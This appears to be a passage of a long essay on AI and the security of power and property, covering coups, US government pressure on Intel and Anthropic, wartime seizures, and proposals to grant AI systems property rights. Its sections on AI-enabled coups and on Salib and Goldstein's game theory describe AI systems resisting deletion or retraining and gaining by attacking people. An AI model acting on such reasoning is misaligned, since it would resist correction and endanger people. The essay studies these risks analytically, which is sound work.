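AI could also make a coup harder. The constitution gave Yoon no power to suspend the National Assembly, so an AI system that reliably followed the law would have refused to help him do it. In July 2025 the Assembly made such orders easier to identify as illegal by voting to bar security forces from obstructing lawmakers or entering its building without the Speaker's permission. An AI system could apply a rule that simple, and unlike a soldier, it would not need courage to refuse an order.

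The case of the eight acquitted officers shows why requiring AI forces to obey the law might still not prevent a coup. An order to guard a server room can be lawful on most nights, and only someone who knows the whole plan can tell when it is part of a coup. A system that checked each order separately might approve all of them. One that checked orders across the whole army together would be much more likely to detect the plot, but it would also be valuable for a plotter to control.

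People also differ from one another more than copies of one AI model do. Suppose a plot needs ten officials to obey in sequence, each with an 80 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If ten copies of the same model fill those jobs and all respond alike, the chance is 80 percent. The real gap is smaller because officials influence one another and plotters can often work around one refusal. Still, the example suggests that an army running on one model would either stop a coup completely or hardly slow it down.

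### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought recommends that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several outside groups. It wants governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's systems are strong enough to carry one out. If each supplier has a 20 percent chance of falling under a plotter's control, an army supplied by one company faces a 20 percent risk. With three independent suppliers, the risk falls below 1 percent if a plotter would need all three, but rises to 49 percent if any one would be enough. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so governments would have to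 limit both what each supplier's machines could do and the number of suppliers.

Some AI companies' published rules already address this problem. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation and that it is concerned AI could remove this check. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still check the result, and whether the action depends on secrecy. Yoon's declaration would have failed the first two tests within an hour. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

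These rules show what the companies intend, but not how a model would behave in a real crisis. Anthropic's constitution also covers its general-access models and allows for specialized models that don't fully fit it. A government might insist on different rules for military systems, and it can apply that pressure lawfully, long before any coup.

Armies still rely on people to occupy buildings, so there is time to settle the rules, though perhaps not much. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as its start date. A single command makes it easier for Congress to see who controls the machines, but a plotter would also have fewer commanders to win over.

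### How many accomplices?

Like Yoon, a company head who wanted to seize power with AI would need other people to cooperate. In the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander argues that Sam Altman, for example, would have to replace OpenAI's alignment team, the people who train its models to behave as intended, with loyalists who were also extremely good at the work, since a mistake could let the AI take power for itself. Alexander compares the plot to a hospital director trying to get his staff to poison patients he dislikes. He says that earlier members of such teams criticized Altman, left and founded competitors, so he doubts that Altman could make their successors keep a far worse secret. If Altman acted early, he would have to hide a weakened team for years, and if he acted late, the government would be watching him as closely as it watches a foreign rival. Altman would also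 need a large lead over every other company and country.

One commenter replies that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to him, and that a company head can do the same without revealing why. Alexander answers that many people did speak out against Stalin, but no authority strong enough to stop him remained. A stronger objection is that a whole company might agree to serve itself at everyone else's expense, leaving no deceived colleagues to report the plan. Another commenter suggests that a plotter could divide the work into steps that each look harmless, much as the Korean plotters divided theirs among officers who did not know the plan.

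The Korean case gives Alexander's view some support. Yoon had appointed his defence minister and several of the commanders, including Kwak, yet Kwak told his troops not to enter the chamber, and many lower-ranking soldiers carried out their orders slowly. But a training team is much smaller than an army, and if AI systems came to do most of the work of training their successors, the number of human accomplices could fall to a handful. Alexander thinks this route needs implausible assumptions about who has access to what, but the strength of that objection depends on how well the company controls access.

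A president who appoints the heads of the army, the police and the AI oversight agency can also legally fill all three posts with loyalists before attempting a coup. Heads of state are among the plotters Forethought worries about, and closer government supervision of AI companies would give a plotting president more control over the companies' systems. It would therefore be safer for parliament and the courts to share in that supervision.

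Plotters would also have reason to hesitate because an AI that only appeared loyal might keep the power it seized. A participant in a discussion of the Forethought report points out that a plotter could not easily have people check the AI, since the purpose of using it is to avoid involving people. This risk would deter careful plotters more than desperate ones.

### What coups do to owners

A coup that ends a government may still leave most property alone. Yoon's decree took away political rights and doctors' freedom to stop work, but it had no provision for seizing land or shares. The Korean won fell about 3 percent against the dollar that night, then recovered part of the loss. Investors evidently expected the coup either to fail or to cost them little.

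Earlier Korean coups had treated owners more harshly. After General Park Chung-hee took power in 1961, his government arrested leading businessmen for illicit wealth and took control of the commercial banks. It soon released the businessmen, who kept ownership of their companies and the income from them but lost much of their control, because they depended on the state for credit and largely invested where it wanted. In 1980 Chun Doo-hwan, the next general to seize power, forced Samsung's broadcaster, TBC, to merge into the state network. TBC's successor, JTBC, was one of the outlets whose electricity Yoon wanted to cut in 2024.

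In Chile in 1973, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Salvador Allende, a socialist who had taken over hundreds of companies and sped up an existing land reform. Pinochet's government returned most of the companies and nearly a third of the expropriated farmland to their former owners. It kept the big copper mines that Allende had nationalized, because they funded much of the state's budget. It also killed or forcibly disappeared about 3,000 people, so a coup that protects property rights may not protect other rights.

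General Juan Velasco seized power in Peru in October 1968 and took over an American-owned oil company within a week. The next year he began one of Latin America's largest land reforms. Over about a decade, the military government expropriated some nine million hectares and gave most of the land to cooperatives and peasant communities. Landlords received much of their compensation in bonds that inflation made nearly worthless. They did worse than Japan's samurai, whose government repaid its bonds in full.

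Michael Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) suggests that Peru's treatment of land was closer to the norm. Using data from 1900 onward, Albertus found that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies. A large landowner in a democracy can usually fight a reform in parliament, in the courts and through the officials who have to carry it out. A dictator can override this opposition, and he has a motive to do so if the landowners are his rivals and his own supporters own little land. Peru's generals mostly came from outside the landed families, and breaking up the estates removed a competing source of power. Albertus and Victor Menaldo also found that Latin American dictators who expropriated the economic elite tended to stay in power longer, partly because expropriation showed their supporters that they were loyal to them.

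This makes a coup dangerous for owners mainly when the new ruler does not depend on them. Pinochet needed business and landowners as allies, whereas Velasco did not need Peru's landlords. A ruler with an AI army might need neither owners nor peasants, so he would have less reason to spare the rich or to give land to the poor. The owners of data centres, chip factories and AI companies would be in a similar position to Peru's landlords, because their property could supply a rival with an army. A retired teacher might well keep her flat, since it would threaten nobody, but she would have no recourse if the ruler later decided to take it.

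## The American government and AI companies, 2025–2026

A government can use the grants, contracts and permits it already controls to gain power over a company, without a coup or a revolution. The American government put this kind of pressure on a chipmaker in 2025 and on an AI developer in 2026. Many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The country has independent courts and a constitution that protects owners, so if ownership of an AI company is insecure there, it is probably insecure almost anywhere.

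### A tenth of Intel

The chipmaker Intel had won billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, but the government had not yet paid most of the money. In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. Eleven days later Trump announced that Intel would give the government a tenth of the company. According to Fortune (2025), he said he had asked for the stake and Intel had said yes.

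Under the terms Intel published, the government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded. It got no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent of the shares at $20 each if Intel ever gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Intel's managers kept nearly all their control, but selling most of that business could now cost the other shareholders money.

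An investor who owned 1 percent of Intel before the deal owned about 0.9 percent afterwards. Trump valued the government's shares at about $11 billion and said the country had paid nothing for them. If Intel would have received the government's $8.9 billion anyway, its shareholders gave away about $11 billion in stock. If the government could lawfully have kept the money, the shareholders sold the stock at a discount of about $2 billion.

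A court has yet to decide how much weight to give the Intel board's approval of the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes documents that WIRED found in a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's directors and the Commerce Department. A Commerce lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. According to the minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive. It accepted the deal two days later. The shareholder calls this extortion, while Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

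A vague threat can be enough to persuade a careful board to accept a deal. At Trump's valuation, the company was worth about $110 billion. Suppose the directors feared that an angry government would scare off customers and cut that value by a tenth, or $11 billion. If the deal cost the other shareholders $2 billion, it was worth accepting if the directors thought the chance of losing the $11 billion was above roughly one in five. The merchants who lent money to the Stuart kings faced a similar calculation.

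Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 federal deals with companies by July 2026, including Intel's, and describes a new Pentagon unit created to make up to $200 billion of them. She welcomes the shareholders' lawsuit because Congress has done so little to question whether these deals are legal.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

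On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to give in. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, although the second implied that it was too important to do without. Losing defence work would have reduced Anthropic's income, and being forced to supply Claude would have reduced its control over the model.

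Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing business with it, even if unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws. On 4 March, the day the notice arrived, his under secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging contract wording with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here".

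Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each law sends challenges to a different court.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Request for emergency relief | Granted in late March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
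| Result | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Kept Claude out of Pentagon systems |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three measures. The memorandum warned of hidden backdoors, but Anthropic had shown that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government no longer disputed this. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the measures she struck down went much further, because Hegseth had also told thousands of private companies to stop buying from Anthropic.

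The appeals court considered the next version of Claude instead of the current one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law it was applying. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

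By that reasoning, almost any AI developer could count as a risk, since all of them shape their models through training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority answered, in effect, that a military at war cannot wait for a supplier to settle its doubts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that AI models with too many constraints might shut down and cause important operations to fail. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to change suppliers than to impose a permanent security label.

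Anthropic's shareholders kept legal ownership of the company. The company kept control of its terms but lost income, which it put at billions of dollars. Its usefulness to the government gave it some protection. In April 2026, while the label was in force, Anthropic offered government agencies a new model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

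On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### Stakes, promises and bans

In June 2026 Trump suggested that the government should own part of the big AI companies. He said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to press reports cited in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 percent stake in itself to reduce political pressure. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. Techdirt calls such plans nationalization and describes them as payments to avoid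 attack. But a 5 percent stake without extra votes would not change who controls the company. If the government passed the shares on to citizens, the arrangement would resemble the ownership schemes of Growiec and colleagues, except that a president would have negotiated it privately with each company.

More people have predicted full nationalization of AI companies than have advocated it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence before the end of the decade, because no start-up could protect it from spies. He thought this might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors, in which shareholders keep their ownership and dividends while the government decides what the company builds.

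The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Anthropic had lost in the appeals court four days before the signing, and companies that saw what happened to it may not feel free to decline the next voluntary commitment.

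According to the magazine Reason, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain early signs of it, and pause advanced AI development. Shareholders in AI companies would keep their shares but lose the chance to own part of a superintelligence, which was much of what they had paid for.

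A government can also tax the owners instead of the companies. In late 2025 a Californian health workers' union drafted a ballot measure for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. A founder whose $10 billion was all in one AI company would owe $500 million. She would probably have to sell shares to pay it, and would lose some of her voting power as a result. The union tried to limit the mobility that worries Trammell and Patel by setting the date so soon after the proposal, but a few billionaires prepared to leave before the deadline.

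| Measure | Title | Income | Control | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | A tenth went to the state | Shared with the state | Almost unchanged | Yes, under threat |
| Anthropic blacklisting | Unchanged | Defence sales lost | Company kept its terms | No |
| Proposed AI stakes | Part would go to the state | Shared with the state | Depends on voting rights | OpenAI reportedly offered |
| White House accord | Unchanged | Small costs | Some outside checks | Formally yes |
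| Superintelligence ban | Unchanged | Future profits lost | Main research forbidden | No |
| Californian tax | Owners might sell some shares | Lower, through the sales | Founders might lose votes | No |

### What the law forbids

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which usually means the market price. At the valuation above, buying all of OpenAI would cost about an eighth of what the federal government spends in a year. Congress could borrow that much if it thought the country's survival depended on the purchase.

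The government also owes nothing for many losses it causes. In 1881 Kansas banned the making of alcohol, which left Peter Mugler's $10,000 brewery worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that Kansas did not have to pay him, because the state had only forbidden a harmful use and had left him the building. Later courts have required payment when a rule destroys all of a property's economic value. Data centres and ordinary chatbots would still be worth a great deal under a ban on superintelligence, so the government probably would not have to pay AI companies.

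A president who wants to seize a company needs authority from Congress. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them. The companies kept title, and their executives stayed on to run the mills for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that Truman had no such power. Congress had not authorized the seizure, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a similar power. Truman handed the mills back at once, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

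The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling limits what a president can do without Congress, so it would not protect AI companies from Congress itself. The ruling worked because Truman obeyed it. The judges had no way to make him give up the mills, so owners who rely on the ruling are relying on later presidents to obey it too.

Through the Defense Production Act, Congress already lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others and direct scarce materials to those orders. The government pays and the owners keep title, but they lose the freedom to choose their customers. The original act also let the president requisition property, until Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. Nobody knows whether the rest of the act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits, let alone retrain it. Such an order would be more like telling a steel company to make a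 new alloy than telling it to ship steel to the army first. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act this way, so no court has had to decide the question.

### What happened in wartime

Borretti expects a state fighting for its existence to take the AI companies regardless of the law. The United States fought two world wars with most of its industry in private hands, so its record is a partial test of that prediction.

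In December 1917 the government took over the railways, under a law Congress had passed the year before. It ran them for 26 months, paid the owners a rent equal to their average profit over three earlier years, and then gave them back. It also took over the telephone and telegraph companies for a year.

During the Second World War the government relied mainly on contracts and orders. In early 1942 it stopped car makers from building civilian cars, and they built tanks and aircraft for it at a profit. It taxed profits above a normal level at up to 95 percent, with a cap on each company's total tax. It built the factories it wanted that private investors would not risk money on, and sold many after the war.

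During the Second World War, the American government seized companies that defied it, mostly over labour disputes. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office because he would not follow the government's orders about a union. The shareholders still owned the company, and the government later returned control to them. Some owners of seized companies won compensation. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 to the Pewee Coal Company for losses the government caused while running its mine in 1943.

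American owners in both wars therefore lost much of their control and income for a few years but almost never lost title. Owners without political allies did much worse. In the First World War the government seized the German company Bayer's American business and sold it, with the Bayer name, to an American rival. In 1942 the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value, and the compensation Congress approved in 1948 covered only a small part of the loss.

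Borretti's best precedent is nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs, and private companies could not own it again until 1964. But the government had paid for the wartime bomb project, so hardly any private investors stood to lose. Private investors have paid for most AI work, so their claims would be much harder to set aside.

On this record, an American government that went to war in the next few years would probably direct the AI companies, tax them heavily and let shareholders keep their shares. It would need the companies' engineers and managers, just as it needed car makers in 1942. The test is less informative about the later stage Borretti has in mind, when machines run the companies. Also, neither war threatened to destroy the United States, and a government that expected to lose everything might not take the time to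 work out a fair rent.

### Months against models

OpenAI released its flagship GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. A year later it was moving at least as fast, releasing GPT-6 Astra by September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI alone was releasing a new leading model every two or three months.

| Step | Time taken | New models from one company in that time |
|---|---|---|
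| Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic | 3 days | 0 |
| Intel, from Tan's White House visit to the deal | 11 days | 0 |
| Steel seizure to Supreme Court ruling, 1952 | 1.8 months | Fewer than 1 |
| White House accord, from signing to the auditor deadline | 3 months | 1 |
| Anthropic's San Francisco case, to judgment | 5.6 months | 2–3 |
| Anthropic's Washington case, to judgment | 6.5 months | 2–3 |
| Intel deal to the hearing in the shareholder's suit | 15.6 months | 5–8 |
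| New York's AI safety law, from passage to taking effect | 18.6 months | 6–9 |

Presidents and ministers can act within days, while courts and legislatures take months or years. The Washington court had even expedited Anthropic's case. The superintelligence bill has hardly started and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Slow courts protect a company's owners when the government must win in court before it can take the company, but they protect the government when it can act first and defend itself later, as it could with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and that period ended about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The court then excused the lack of advance warning, partly because Anthropic had been able to object afterwards.

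Judges can narrow this gap with orders that freeze a dispute until they decide it. Lin issued one less than a month after Anthropic sued. The Washington court refused because it found that Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). An owner's protection against a quick seizure may therefore depend mainly on how a few judges weigh financial harm against national security in the first weeks.

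Slow procedure protects the public less than it protects owners. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a clause allowing all lawful uses protects people only as well as laws passed before surveillance could be automated in these ways. Congress could close the gap with a statute, but in 2026 the protection came from one company's terms of use. That protection did not last long, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed them in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

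Slow procedure sometimes protects the public. The need for an act of Congress to nationalize an AI company gives opponents time to organize before a president could take control of its models. Legislators can also write rules that still apply as models change, such as requiring every new model to pass an independent test before release. Slow procedure is weakest in a fast takeoff. If AI went from human ability to far greater ability within three months, lawsuits as long as Anthropic's could begin before the change and end after it.

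### When the company is stronger

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The evidence in court did not support this, because Anthropic's limits on Claude's use were only contract terms and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic could, however, refuse to supply the next model. That power grows with a company's lead, and a government that had built its army around one supplier's AI would struggle to survive a refusal.

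Borretti doubts that a company could ever overpower a state, because states do not let companies own nuclear weapons or fighter jets and would not let them own AI weapons either. The East India Company is a counterexample. By the early nineteenth century, this British trading company governed much of India and had roughly twice as many soldiers as Britain's own army. Parliament nevertheless took over the company's territories and army in 1858, after a great rebellion in India discredited its rule. The shareholders lost all control but kept receiving a dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

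Parliament could do this because the directors lived in London and the company needed Parliament's permission to exist. The American government has similar power over AI companies because its police can reach their staff and many of their data centres. That power would weaken if a company's AI systems could defend its computers, or if officials relied on those systems to learn what the company was doing.

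The government may also not know how powerful a company's AI has made it. Anthropic voluntarily briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. Owning shares in a company would not necessarily keep the government informed, since the Intel deal gave it a tenth of the company but no right to information. An outside auditor with access to unreleased models would tell the government much more, as long as the auditor did not depend on the company for future contracts.

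## Giving AI systems property, and the Cherokee precedent

In every case so far, people took property or power from other people, but AI systems with aims of their own would be a new kind of party. Human owners would be safe from these systems only if the systems could not take human property or had some reason to leave it alone. Several writers want to give them a reason by letting them own property. These writers do not assume the systems would be conscious or care about people.

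### Why each side might attack first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, Virginia Law Review) starts from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company gains by deleting or retraining the old system, and the law allows it. The old system would then achieve almost nothing it wants, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will take the company's side, so the system also has a reason to disable them.

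The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability, because much weaker systems could not resist people and far stronger ones would have little to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, and each player can attack or hold back. The numbers they assign to the outcomes are only illustrative.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
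| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems hold back | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Fighting destroys resources, so the two sides together get 6,000 from peace and only 2,000 from war. But AI systems do better by attacking whatever people do. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people stay peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if people attack. People face the same incentives, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Threatening to punish AI systems would not help, because they already expect to be deleted.

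A right not to be shut down could lead AI systems to obey people, but in the model this depends on the exact payoffs. With the original numbers, people who respected the right could still make the systems work for them, but they would get 3,500 instead of 5,000, and the systems would get 1,500 instead of nothing. The systems would then obey, because attacking people who were also acting against them would bring only 1,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the systems, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone.

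AI systems would also find it hard to trust such a right. The more generous it was, the more people would give up by honoring it, and they could withdraw it whenever they felt strong enough. London's merchants had the same reason to doubt the Stuart kings.

### What trade changes

A treaty against attacking would be worthless too, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary contracts instead. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gives the example of people who trade an AI system some computing time for a cure for one kind of cancer. A court could enforce either side of that bargain. AI systems would need the right to make contracts, own what they earned and sue anyone who damaged them or their property. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their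 own interests.

In the model, each side gets 3 from a completed exchange and 1 if there is no deal. Without courts, someone who took the goods and did not pay would get 5 and the victim nothing, so neither side would risk a deal. With courts, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep their word. A successful attack earns 5,000, far more than one exchange, but it ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have from attacking.

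This calculation is too favourable to trade, because it counts a gain in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would simply mean more exchanges were needed. It could do more damage than that. If a gain one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain now, trade that goes on forever is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI system that discounted each round by more than 0.06 percent would therefore do better by attacking, however long trade lasted. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of about 20 percent a year. The chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so a system that expected people to become useless within a few years might not wait. Real trade could be worth far more each day than the model assumes, but the gains still have to be large compared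 with what the system could seize.

Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes, the other being conflict. Like Hume's two rowers, each side wants to do what it expects the other to do, so a side that expects an attack does best to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people can still force AI systems to work for nothing. Giving up that free labor would be a sacrifice, which makes it better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that this would lower the risk of deception and manipulation.

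The rights would come with duties. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems that own property from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also would not let the systems copy themselves freely, because the copies could soon outnumber people. In their view, property makes these duties enforceable, because a system with nothing to lose cannot be fined.

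They cite, as evidence that trade reduces violence, a randomized trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that finds less conflict between countries that depend on each other economically. But trade doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

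People would also need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think human labor might still be worth buying even if AI systems were better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning he gives up less to do the job. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers if doing the repairs itself would take computing time from something it valued more.

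Trade protects people only while they do not use up whatever AI systems are short of. People do not consume computer chips, so a system that lacked chips could gain by hiring them. For a system that lacked energy, each worker would be a waste of power, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Trade therefore protects people best in the economy that Trammell and Patel call partially automated, where people are still useful and the forecast of extreme concentration fails anyway.

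### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He wants AI systems to have property rights even if they don't need people. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, he describes an economy in which AI systems do all the work and people live entirely off what they own. Under his proposal, AI systems with stable goals could refuse work, earn wages and hold shares or land. People could own anything except those systems.

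Assadi's reason is the same one he gives for why other Americans leave Alaska alone. An AI owner that saw others seize human property would wonder whose property they would take next. Assadi thinks this would worry even highly productive systems, because newer models would eventually make them obsolete. They would then have savings but no useful work, as people would, so they would not want to have helped set a precedent for taking everything from owners who produce nothing.

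The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks why the owners could not protect only the useful systems. Assadi answers that nearly every system would expect to become useless eventually. The few that did not might still depend on others that did, which could strike, demand higher pay or destroy the computers they ran on. Filan points out that the strongest systems could replace striking workers by running copies of themselves on the same computers. The rest of America could not copy its best workers to replace Alaskans if it conquered Alaska.

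The argument depends on AI systems continuing to become obsolete. If they could upgrade themselves indefinitely, they would have less reason to protect owners who had fallen behind. Assadi replies that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, although he does not rely on this. Filan thinks upgrades would be easier for AI systems, because engineers can design them to be upgraded, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

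Assadi also expects that letting AI systems own property would encourage companies to align them. A company that could not take its system's wages would recover its costs only if it had trained the system to want to repay them. If nobody knew how to do this, companies would have little reason to build such systems, so the rule would in effect pause AI development, but only when alignment was hard. Filan objects that a company able to make a system hand over its wages could probably also make it respect human property. Assadi agrees that the rights would then add little to people's safety, but he expects the aims of later generations of AI systems to drift from those of the first.

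In exchange for this protection, people would lose much of their share of wealth, as they do in Growiec and colleagues' model. Millidge opposes self-supporting AI agents partly for that reason. Assadi thinks AI systems will control most property regardless of the law, so he sees little to lose by recognizing that control. But a ban on AI ownership would at least keep the legal titles, and any income from them, in human hands for as long as people could enforce it.

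### The rival arrangements

Existing property rights are a focal point, and AI systems might agree on a different one. Assadi considers three alternatives.

The first is that a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have nobody to fear and would not need anyone else's confidence, so Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain it. He thinks this would require an explosion of progress in AI software, in which each improvement made the next one easier. In Davidson and Eth's model, whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

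Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently exceeded 1. But he puts the chance of a sudden software explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because the AI systems would have to use existing chips and produce all their own training data. He also expected a gradual takeoff because models were so uneven. At the end of 2025, they could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book flights. Models have since become much better at long practical tasks, which weakens that second reason.

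Another possibility is that only systems with superhuman skill at cooperating would have property rights. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would remove the two main obstacles to bargains, which are that each party has information it cannot safely reveal and that neither can bind its future self. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that a difference in skill does not have to lead to theft. For example, Amazon does not take a beach ice cream vendor's cart, even though it is far better organized than he is.

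Another explanation for the ice cream seller's safety is that the police do not work for Amazon. If Amazon's staff took his cart, he could call them, and they also serve other citizens who want protection from theft. He would be much less safe if Amazon ran the police. The comparison therefore applies to people and the strongest AI systems only if some power that values the rule against theft can protect people from those systems.

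The last alternative is property for AI systems and none for people. Assadi points out that groups differ in many ways and few of those differences lead to wars of extermination. He thinks AI systems would be more likely to unite against people if people denied them all rights, and he cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. If the law let AI systems co-own companies with people, the division between the two might matter less.

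Assadi's historical examples suggest that a gradual takeoff would be safer. Spain made the Aztec royal family part of its nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and lost them only after independence. His clearest case of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century took the whole island from people who had far simpler technology and no central authority to negotiate with. Assadi infers that people would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI system had worked within human law for years.

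He estimates a 5 to 10 percent risk of something like human extinction or enslavement even if AI systems have property rights, and thinks the risk might be twice as high if they don't.

### When would taking pay?

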